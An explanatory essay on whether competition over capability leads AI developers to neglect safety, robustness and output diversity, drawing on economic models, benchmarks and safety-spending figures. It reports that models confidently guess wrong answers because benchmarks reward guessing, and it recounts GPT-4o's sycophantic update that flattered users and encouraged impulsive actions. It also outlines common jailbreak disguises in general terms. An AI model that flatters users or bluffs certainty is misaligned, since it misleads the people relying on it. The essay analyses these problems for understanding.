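# Does building language models for capability leave safety, robustness and diversity neglected?

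## What would it mean for safety, robustness and diversity to be neglected?

Large language models, which underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their developers compete largely on capability, meaning how well a model performs tasks such as coding, mathematics or answering questions. Critics argue that this competition leads developers to give too little attention to safety (whether a model avoids giving harmful help), robustness (whether its behaviour stays correct when its input changes) and output diversity (whether it gives varied answers to open questions). Part of their evidence is that small models sometimes do better on these attributes than large ones from the same developer. The strength of that evidence depends on how developers make models of different sizes, how researchers score each attribute, and what "neglect"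 means.

### How developers make a language model

Training starts with an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, which software splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, explains the next step with an example. After the words "The study found that", a model might assign a probability of 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", and smaller shares to thousands of other tokens. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the token that came next in the text. If that token was "participants", the penalty is −ln(0.08), or about 2.5. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the penalty would be slightly smaller next time, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model, which can continue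 almost any text but does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones.

Those habits come from post-training, which is everything that happens afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference training, people or other models rate its answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, also describes training that rewards the model for correct answers on tasks where answers can be checked, such as mathematics and code.

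Few developers publish how much training they do at each stage, but the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, does so for its Olmo models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the larger model first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens, then on much smaller sets chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and the handling of long documents. This training took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 graphics processors, while post-training took about nine days.

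Ettinger and colleagues used those nine days of post-training to improve mathematics, coding and instruction following, among other things, so the figure doesn't measure time spent on safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capability gains across the industry have come increasingly from post-training since January 2025. A company can therefore spend heavily on post-training but put very little of that money into safety. Some safety work also happens outside the model, in filters that block harmful requests or answers, so a product and the bare model inside it can have different safety scores.

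### Size, and why developers sell families

The internal numbers that training adjusts are the model's parameters, and a model's size is the count of them. The largest Llama 3.1 model from Meta has 405 billion. Apple's on-device model has about 3 billion, according to the survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025). People usually call a model small if it has fewer than about 10 billion. Larger models can usually do more tasks and do them better, as Barolo puts it, provided that the training data and computing power grow too. They also cost more to run, since in the standard design every parameter takes part in producing every token. (Some newer designs use only a fraction of their parameters at a time, so "size" can mean two different numbers.)

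Customers differ in how much capability they need, so developers sell model families, which offer several sizes under one name. In March 2026, OpenAI released two small versions of its GPT-5.4 model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* recommended the smaller one for jobs such as sorting and extracting data, and described systems in which a large model plans the work and passes simpler tasks to small ones. The prices below come from Willison's *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano* (2026), and the scores come from OpenAI.

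| | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens of output | $15.00 | $4.50 | $1.25 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 57.7% | 54.4% | 52.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 75.1% | 60.0% | 46.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 93.0% | 88.0% | 82.8% |

Nano costs a twelfth of the full price but scores five points lower on one coding test and almost 29 points lower on the other. Anthropic's *Claude models explained* describes the company's own range, from Haiku up to Fable, in similar terms, saying that the classes differ mainly in how hard a problem they can handle, and in price and speed. Small models are also useful where the data should stay on a phone or laptop. For that reason, *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) treats them as a separate deployment choice with their own training methods, rather than simply as smaller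 versions of large models.

That last point complicates any comparison by size, because two models in the same family may have been trained quite differently. Developers often make the smaller model by distillation, which trains it on the outputs of a larger one. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) notes that Google made Gemini 1.5 Flash from Gemini 1.5 Pro this way.

### What researchers measure

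**Capability** is the easiest to score. A user asks a model to fix a bug in a program, and the program then either works or doesn't. A benchmark is a fixed set of such problems, and the score is the share that the model solves.

**Safety** here means that a model avoids giving harmful help or acting harmfully while still answering harmless requests. For example, a safe model refuses to explain how to make a toxic gas at home but will explain how to kill a process on a computer. Researchers need to measure both the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it refuses, called over-refusal, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first measure. HELM Safety, a test suite that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) follows from year to year, includes XSTest to test this balance.

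People who want harmful help usually disguise their requests. They wrap the request in a role-play, split it into innocent-looking parts, or add text that confuses the model. These attempts are called jailbreaks, and the attack success rate is the share of them that draw a harmful answer. Unlike with most scores, a lower rate is better, but papers such as *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) label it only as a "safety score" from 0 to 100, so a careless reader can mistake the worst model for the best. AILuminate, a benchmark with five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent", tests both plain and disguised requests. Stanford HAI reports that nearly every system scored lower on the disguised ones, some by a full grade or more.

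**Robustness** covers both hostile inputs like these and innocent changes, such as spelling mistakes or a regional dialect. A customer whose question contains either should get the same correct answer as anyone else. Robustness is usually scored by the accuracy lost, which is the share of questions a model gets right before the change minus the share it gets right afterward. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian test of common-sense reasoning when the questions were changed from the standard language to a dialect.

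Even this simple subtraction leaves a choice about how to compare models. Stanford HAI also describes a benchmark called KaBLE, which tests how models handle false beliefs. Newer models got 95% right when the belief was attributed to a third person and 62.6% when the user stated it as their own. Older models went from 79% to 52.5%. The newer models lost more points (32 against 27), but they were right more often under both wordings. Both groups lost about a third of their starting score. People could cite this result as evidence either that robustness is getting worse or that it is getting better.

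**Output diversity** is how many meaningfully different answers a model gives when a user repeatedly asks the same open question. Models can vary their answers because they draw each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature makes unlikely tokens more or less likely to be drawn. In practice, if a user asks a model for a riddle ten times, the answers often resemble one another, whereas ten people would probably give close to ten different riddles.

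In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) count the distinct answers a model gives in ten tries. They treat two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names counts as the same story. To apply this rule at scale, they labelled 1,000 pairs of answers by hand and trained a small model to imitate their judgement. On 100 further pairs, it agreed with them 79% of the time. Self-BLEU, an older measure, counts overlapping phrases, so it can treat paraphrases as diverse.

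Variety is worthless if the extra answers are bad, so Zhang and colleagues add a second score that includes quality:

utility = (1 − p) / (1 − pᵏ) × Σ pⁱ⁻¹ · nᵢ · uᵢ

The sum runs over the *k* answers. *uᵢ* is the quality of answer *i* on a scale of 1 to 10, and *nᵢ* is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The patience *p*, set at 0.8, is the chance that the user asks for another answer. A model that gives ten different answers of quality 8 scores 8, while one that gives the same answer of quality 8 ten times scores about 1.8. With a patience near zero, the two models score about the same. Most benchmarks work this way because they look at only one answer. Because diversity depends on comparing several answers, it also differs from creativity in the everyday sense. Anthropic credits its larger models with more creativity, which could well be true of each answer on its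 own even if the ten answers are much alike.

### Two meanings of neglect

"Neglect" can refer to what developers do or to how their models turn out. Neglect of effort means devoting less money, staff or computing time to an attribute such as safety than its importance to users and the public would justify. A lag in outcome means that the attribute stays level or gets worse while capability rises, regardless of how much effort went into it.

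A lack of effort and a lagging outcome can each occur without the other. A company might put a third of its researchers on stopping jailbreaks and still see attackers succeed 10% of the time through three generations of increasingly capable models, because attackers invent new tricks just as quickly. Safety would then lag behind capability even though the company hadn't neglected it. The same company might have no one working on misspelled input, yet each new model could handle it better than the last because it trains on more web text, spelling mistakes included.

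Real cases are less clear-cut. Developers split text into pieces of words because no list of whole words could be complete, and this also gave models some tolerance of typing errors, as Barolo points out. Jailbreaks are closer to the opposite case, in which developers work on a problem but don't fully solve it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers have added safeguards and attacks have become harder, but users can still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps.

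Neglect of effort is harder to establish than a lag in outcome, because it requires a judgement about how much effort would be enough. A safety budget of 5% might be far too little or quite sufficient, depending on how likely the harms are and what the next million dollars would buy. Establishing a lag in outcome requires only a clear comparison, but it is easy to confuse comparing successive generations with comparing large and small models of the same date. Most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, and those from 2023 score lower, so on that suite safety has risen along with capability over time. Large models could still do worse than small ones released in the same year.

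### The claim in three links

Put in full, the critics' argument from small and large models has three links:

1. Larger or more capable models do worse on the attribute.
2. They do worse because developers gave the attribute less effort.
3. Developers gave it less effort because of commercial pressure.

Test scores can help show whether larger models do worse on safety, robustness or diversity. Each attribute needs its own comparison, and the best comparisons use the same test and settings for many models, including several sizes from each family. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 models and found that the larger ones in a family often gave less varied answers, which is evidence about diversity but not about refusals or jailbreaks.

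Scores can't show why a model does worse. Finding the reason requires records of the staff, computing time, training data and testing devoted to each attribute or, better, experiments that add effort and measure the effect. Neglect becomes a plausible explanation if a modest change in training restores variety to a large model without making anything else worse, while a trade-off looks more likely if every gain in variety reduces safety or accuracy. Public reporting is a poor substitute for such records. Stanford HAI found that leading developers publish few results on shared safety benchmarks, but cautioned that they also run internal tests, which they rarely disclose in comparable form.

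Neglect is also an odd explanation for why a small model beats a large one. The large model is usually the flagship, so one would expect it to get more attention of every kind. The explanation works only if the developer did less for the large model, or if the same effort achieves less as models grow. Critics who rely on these comparisons need to show one or the other.

The claim that commercial pressure causes neglect is about motive, so evidence for it would come from internal documents, decisions made close to launch dates, and comparisons between developers who face more and less competition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that the pace of development can create pressure to put speed before risk management, which makes the link credible, but it does not measure the effect. Other pressures could produce the same result. Zhang and colleagues found that over 90% of 67 benchmark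 papers from two research conferences judged models on a single answer, so a developer who followed academic custom would have little reason to work on variety. Olmo 3 comes from a nonprofit, but its stated targets are much the same as those a company with a product to sell would choose: reasoning over long documents, function calling, coding, instruction following, general chat and knowledge recall.

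## Why might commercial pressure crowd out other attributes, and why might it not?

A company can care about safety and still spend too little on it. Suppose buyers can easily find out how well a language model writes code, but not how well it resists attacks. The company then gains far more customers by spending another million dollars on coding than on resisting attacks. Economists studied this problem in teachers and builders three decades before ChatGPT appeared.

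### When buyers reward only what they can measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study contracts in which one party pays another to divide effort among several tasks. They discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

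The mathematics supports the opponents under certain conditions. A worker chooses how much effort to put into a measured task and an unmeasured one, and earns a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. If an hour of work is equally tiring on either task, any bonus makes the measured task the better use of every hour, so effort on the unmeasured task falls to zero.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home renovation. A homeowner can check whether the builder finishes on time but can't easily measure care and attention to detail, without which the job is worth nothing. The best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for speed, because a builder who gains nothing by hurrying is willing to divide the time as the homeowner asks. (This assumes that people will do some work without a bonus.)

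Buyers are like the homeowner, an AI developer is like the builder, and high benchmark scores are like the early finish. Buyers can't copy the fixed wage, because millions of them can't agree to stop rewarding capability. But a company can do something similar internally. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, which would favour a separate safety team that managers don't judge by benchmark gains. They also find that restrictions can replace rewards when performance is hard to measure. One such restriction is a rule that no model ships until it passes a safety review.

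The result is so stark because the two tasks compete for the same effort. In a more general version, the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of slightly more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ is how much work on one task adds to the difficulty of the other. If it is positive, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. If it is negative, work on one makes the other easier and the bonus helps both. Much of the disagreement about AI companies is really about the sign of C₁₂, that is, whether making a language model more capable makes it harder or easier to make it safe.

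### A worked example

Real developers don't spend nothing on safety, so a milder version is more useful. Suppose a developer splits a budget B between capability (x) and safety (y) to maximise

a√x + b√y

where a and b are how strongly buyers reward each. The square roots give diminishing returns: four times the spending brings twice the benefit. At the best split, the last dollar earns the same in either use, so a/(2√x) = b/(2√y). Rearranging gives y/x = b²/a², and because x + y = B, the share that goes to safety is

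y/B = b² / (a² + b²)

| | a | b | Safety share | Safety spending from $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers can see little of a model's safety | 3 | 1 | 10% | $10 million |
| Better disclosure lets buyers reward it more | 3 | 2 | 31% | $31 million |
| The public's own weights | 3 | 3 | 50% | $50 million |

Spending on an attribute rises with the square of how strongly buyers reward it, so if buyers reward capability three times as strongly as safety, capability gets nine times as much spending.

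If the company's budget grows to $1 billion while a and b stay at 3 and 1, safety spending rises from $10 million to $100 million. The company can truthfully announce a tenfold increase, but safety's share of the budget is still 10%, and the gap between actual spending and what the public would choose has grown from $40 million to $400 million. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* that safety work should improve the balance between safety and general capabilities, which hasn't changed in this example.

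With the public's own weights of 3 and 3, a 10% share still delivers about 89% of the benefit of an even split, which is a real but modest loss. The example would badly understate the loss if underspending risked a catastrophe, because a smooth curve like a square root can't represent that risk.

### Races between developers

Competition can make the split worse by raising a. If a slightly better model wins most customers, a might be 6 rather than 3, which would cut the safety share from 10% to under 3%.

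Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, analyse an extreme case in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest *c − s* wins, so precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

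Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, and all have chosen the same *s*. If one team cuts its precaution by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s·e*. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting when the gain and the loss balance, at *se*/μ = 1/*n*. So

s = μ / (en)

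or full precaution if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, *s* is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams are only half as hostile (*e* = 0.5), both take full precautions and the risk disappears. Knowledge makes things worse. If the two hostile teams learn how capable they are, the risk rises from 50% to 67%.

This race ends once, with a single winner, whereas chatbot companies release new models every few months and share the market. It also has no customers who could refuse to buy an unsafe product. The race is therefore better evidence about a contest for a decisive lead than about ordinary flaws in this year's models.

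Races that continue over time can turn out differently. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower capability development so that safety research could catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses whether two profit-seeking firms might slow down in this way. Each firm continually chooses its speed, from pausing to racing, while progress in safety raises a threshold. In one pattern of play, the firm that is behind always races, but the leader stops at a chosen distance above the threshold and waits for safety or its rival to catch up.

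Whether firms hold back depends on the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a game by Fudenberg and Koh in which firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for these firms to hold back, the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found. This is probably because the teams in Armstrong's model choose once and can't react, while firms in a continuing race can pause in response to a rival's actions. Publishing capability results could therefore help or hurt, depending on whether developers can react to one another.

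There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants and had them choose repeatedly between a safe move, which advanced them one step, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but added to the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants often chose the unsafe move, even when the maximum risk was 90%.

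The experiment didn't support the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. Unsafe choices were about equally common at 60% and 90%, and people's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In an exploratory analysis of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor was the opponent's last move, with people tending to answer unsafe play with unsafe play. Those who had fallen behind also took more risks, but that result was weaker and depended on the statistical model. Every pair was in a race, so the experiment can't show that racing makes people less careful than working alone. It does suggest that one careless developer can make others careless.

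### Tests that reward guessing

Benchmarks can distort effort even without a race between developers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this happens with hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries, it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess partly because benchmarks reward it. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while "I don't know" has none. If two models know the same things, the one that always guesses gets the higher score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. Human raters can add to the problem,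 according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), because they often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and preference training teaches models to favor confident answers too.

A later paper on the same argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple remedy on 4,326 factual questions. A model answers each question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The percentages of wrong answers below come from comparing the paper's scores with and without a one-point penalty for errors.

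| | Right answers, before and after | Wrong answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% |

GPT-5 made about two-thirds fewer errors, but its accuracy fell by seven points. Most people who rely on a chatbot for facts would probably accept that trade-off, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The experiment doesn't show that any company has rejected such a remedy for this reason.

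Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. If the instructions say to answer only when more than *t* confident, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which is three points at a threshold of 75%. For a model that is 60% sure, answering then has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and abstaining scores zero, so it should abstain. When the later experiment stated the scoring rule this way, the remedy improved the scores of all four models, so the conflict between accuracy and honesty about uncertainty came largely from the scoring.

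Confident errors remain common. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers had no hedge. Hedges were somewhat informative, since 64% of hedged answers were wrong, but a user who trusted every unhedged answer would still have been wrong 40% of the time.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* calls it a misconception that only larger models can avoid hallucinations, since models can abstain when uncertain. A small model that abstains often could therefore make fewer false statements than a larger one that knows more.

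Suppose a language model can produce ten good riddles and raters slightly prefer one. On a test that scores a single answer, the model does best by giving that riddle every time. A nonprofit would face the same incentive, so poor variety on its own is weak evidence of commercial pressure.

### The commercial case for safety

The main reply is that buyers already reward safety more than critics think. A travel agency, for example, doesn't want a chatbot that invents legal rights for customers who cancel a booking. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, give three reasons for a company to do safety research: it protects the company's reputation with customers and recruits, helps the company comply with regulation, and can make its products more useful.

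The last reason matters most for the theory because it suggests that C₁₂ is sometimes negative. Researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used form of preference training, as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots more helpful. In the budget example, if safety work improves the product enough to add 1 to b, the safety share rises from 10% to 31%, just as it would with better disclosure.

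But this incentive favours only some kinds of safety work. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39% were on better use of human feedback. Only one was about building small examples of deceptive AI on which to test safety methods, and none was about dangers from AI systems interacting with one another. Delaney and colleagues didn't expect companies' incentives to work on either topic to grow much. These counts may miss some work because companies don't publish everything, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies choose safety work for its usefulness to them.

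Competition can also increase safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. Accidents cost these businesses money, so a business that reduces accidents can serve customers more cheaply and take sales from its rivals. In the model, competing businesses generally spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's total profit.

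The supplier that trains the model, by contrast, may invest too little in safety, because its safety work helps every business that uses the model but it can't collect the full value of that help in fees. If this is right, the companies that underinvest are the ones critics accuse. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that extra safety work never makes the model less useful. Even safety spending above the level that is best for industry profits may not be enough for the public.

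Liability and reputation give companies the most reason to prevent harms that people can trace to their source. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that many of these fall on people who never bought the product. For example, when someone uses an AI tool to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim isn't the customer. Longer testing might reduce such harms, but it also gives less cautious rivals time to take market share.

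Commercial incentives differ between the attributes. A business whose chatbot fails on misspelled questions will hear about it from customers, so robustness to innocent changes in the input has a strong commercial case. Refusing dangerous requests mostly protects people other than the customer, but the company suffers if the harm becomes public. Output diversity has the weakest commercial case because someone who asks for one riddle can't see that thousands of others got the same one.

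Finally, richer companies can afford more safety work. Critics point out that the share spent on safety stays at 10%, but total spending matters more than the share for work that costs the same whatever the company's size. If a good defence against jailbreaks costs $30 million, for example, a developer can't build it with a safety budget of $10 million but can with $100 million.

### A case that both sides can claim

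In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

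The update combined several changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users seemed to like it in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group and compare the results. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good test results and released the update.

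This looks much like Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of teachers. OpenAI rewarded what it could measure, and a quality it couldn't measure got worse. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its later account, it also said it had used tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress, not to block a launch.

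Defenders can point out that OpenAI reversed the update within days and promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. The multitask theory supports using this kind of restriction for qualities that are hard to measure.

The critics have the stronger argument about measurement, but the episode provides little evidence about competition. OpenAI mentions no rival's launch or deadline in its account, and a company with no competitors could also have trusted thumbs-up ratings too much. The quick reversal is encouraging, but sycophancy was easy to notice once millions of people were using the model. A company might not respond the same way to a gradual loss of variety or a weakness that only skilled attackers find.

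### Where the predictions differ

Both sides expect companies to fix obvious and embarrassing faults, so another example of a company quickly doing so wouldn't support either side. They disagree about faults that buyers can't see. If commercial pressure crowds out other attributes, these faults should be the slowest to improve, and a trusted public test for them should change how much developers spend on fixing them. If buyers and liability already provide enough incentive, a new test should mostly confirm that developers were already handling these faults well.

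Critics expect developers to test less when a rival is about to launch, and expect those under less competitive pressure to make safer models at the same level of capability. Tsoy's analysis, however, suggests that competing businesses that deploy language models will generally spend more on safety than they would if they set their spending together to maximise joint profit.

On the commercial case, a developer's flagship should be safer than its small models. Crowding out could make a small model safer instead, but not easily. Suppose people buy the small model mainly because it is cheap, so that a and b are both 1 and half its budget goes to safety. If 10% of the flagship's budget goes to safety, the small model gets more safety money only if its total budget is more than a fifth of the flagship's.

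If commercial pressure or poor benchmarks cause the neglect, researchers should find many cheap remedies that make nothing else worse but that developers haven't adopted, because these remedies don't raise the scores buyers look at. They should find few if companies already have good reasons to adopt such remedies. This is perhaps the clearest difference between the two explanations.

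## How much effort and disclosure goes to safety compared with capability?

No leading developer publishes accounts showing how much money, staff and computing time it spends on safety. Such accounts would be the simplest way to check whether developers neglect it. A few partial figures came out in 2026, and outsiders have tried to fill the gaps by counting research papers, checking which test results companies release, and grading companies' conduct. Almost all of this evidence is about safety. Little covers robustness, and none measures effort on output diversity.

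### Computing time, staff and money

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, describes how the company divides its computing power. It reports that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*.

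The 6% figure covers a single week, and it may understate the effort spent on safety because safety research may need less computing power than other research. Training a new model can occupy thousands of processors for weeks. Checking whether the finished model refuses to explain how to make a toxic gas uses a tiny fraction of that computing power, though it may require several skilled people. A company could have a fifth of its researchers working on safety and still report a computing share of 6%. The boundary between safety and capability work is also partly a matter of choice. Preference training that teaches a model both to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests could count as safety work, capability work or half of each.

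Safety's 6% share of research computing is hard to convert into dollars. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, but that presumably includes the cost of answering customers' questions. Safety's share would be about $300 million for the quarter if research accounted for half of the total, or about $120 million if it accounted for a fifth. Either amount would pay for a lot of safety work.

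Anthropic also wrote that it would expect its figures to change if developers coordinated on the pace of AI development. This is unusual first-hand support for the idea that competition affects how a developer divides its resources. But Anthropic's chief executive was calling for such coordination at the time, so the company had a reason to make the point.

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In May 2024 *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors and that the team had never received close to 20%. OpenAI disbanded the team that month after both of the team's leaders left. OpenAI still had three years to provide the computing power, so the shortfall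 alone didn't break the promise, but disbanding the team makes it hard to believe that OpenAI was only slow to deliver.

According to Constantin (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs. If that applied to all of a company's research, monitoring would take a sixth of the total, nearly three times Anthropic's 6%. But monitoring catches problems in the systems a company is running today, while the 2023 promise was for research on much more powerful ones, so the two 20% figures aren't comparable.

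Figures on staff are even scarcer. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports a survey in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked nine companies how many technical staff they had on safety research teams. Five companies returned the survey, and only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number. It reported "10+" for a team that works on immediate problems such as jailbreaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described their teams without giving their size.

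Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) made a rough outside estimate of safety staffing in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, and compared the investment in safety roles to a rounding error. According to *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety, or 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI.

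The 3.4% figure is hard to interpret because a "safety" job could mean alignment research, attacking models to find weaknesses, moderating content or writing policy. It also compares safety staff with all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. If a third of those 11,000 people did technical work, the safety share of technical staff would be about 10%. The contrast between OpenAI and xAI is harder to attribute to definitions, because a team of two or three people would be small under any plausible definition of safety work.

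None of these companies has published its total spending on safety. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute about two related sums, but neither is a budget for making its own models safer. The OpenAI Foundation, its nonprofit arm, has committed an initial $25 billion to curing disease and to "AI resilience", which includes independent testing and safety research. The foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion of this in the year from March 2026. OpenAI also set aside $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health and received more than 1,000 applications, which works out to less than $2,000 per application.

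### Research papers

Papers are easier to count than budgets. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six leading American universities, published from January 2020 to March 2025. They used a language model to identify papers on safety and reliability. They counted 383 such papers against a total of 2,157 for the companies (18%), and 795 against 6,104 for the universities (13%). However, the study's overall total is the sum of all four numbers, so the larger counts may exclude the safety papers, which would make the shares 15% and 12%. When they divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, the shares were 16% and 12%.

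Companies published proportionally more on safety than universities did, which counts against the simplest charge of neglect. If commercial pressure were crowding safety out of research, one would expect the reverse, because university researchers don't have a chatbot to sell. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each had more citations for safety and reliability papers than any of the six universities.

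But companies choose what to publish, and they have good reason to keep their best capability research secret. Suppose 6 of a company's 100 projects are about safety. If it publishes all 6 but only 28 of the other 94, safety makes up 18% of its papers. Universities have less reason for secrecy, so their 13% is probably closer to safety's real share of their work. The corporate average also mostly reflects Google DeepMind, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the corporate papers once credit is divided among authors.

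The same problem affects attempts to track individual companies over time. In *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke used a language model to classify 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by title. The safety share had risen at OpenAI and fallen steadily at Anthropic. One reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which Finke hadn't included. Another argued that the question can't be answered from public data, since leading developers rarely share research that improves their best models.

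Strauss and colleagues found that corporate safety research concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means training a model to behave as intended. Both mostly happen before a product reaches the public. The researchers also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with risks that appear once people use AI, such as misinformation, addictive features and errors in medical settings. They found such words in 4% of corporate papers and 6% of academic ones. The table shows the five areas that are largest or closest to chatbot use, with each count also given as a share of the group's generative AI papers.

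| Topic | Academic papers | Corporate papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |

The numbers support a narrower claim than Strauss and colleagues' conclusion that companies "severely neglect" these risks. Most of the gap between companies and academics comes from medicine and misinformation, and universities with medical schools would write more about hospitals. Companies gave about the same small share of their papers to persuasion and flattery as academics did, and twice the share to hallucinations and coding errors. That last difference fits the commercial case for safety well, because customers notice an invented fact or a broken program. Companies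 gave misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer, about a third of the share that academics did.

Still, companies have a special responsibility to study the harms that arise when people use their models, because they hold the evidence. OpenAI can see how millions of ChatGPT conversations develop, while a university researcher has to rely on news reports and the few chat logs that become public. Records of those conversations could also help people who sue the company, which gives it a reason not to publish what it finds. Companies may study the records privately, but nobody else can check or use results they don't publish.

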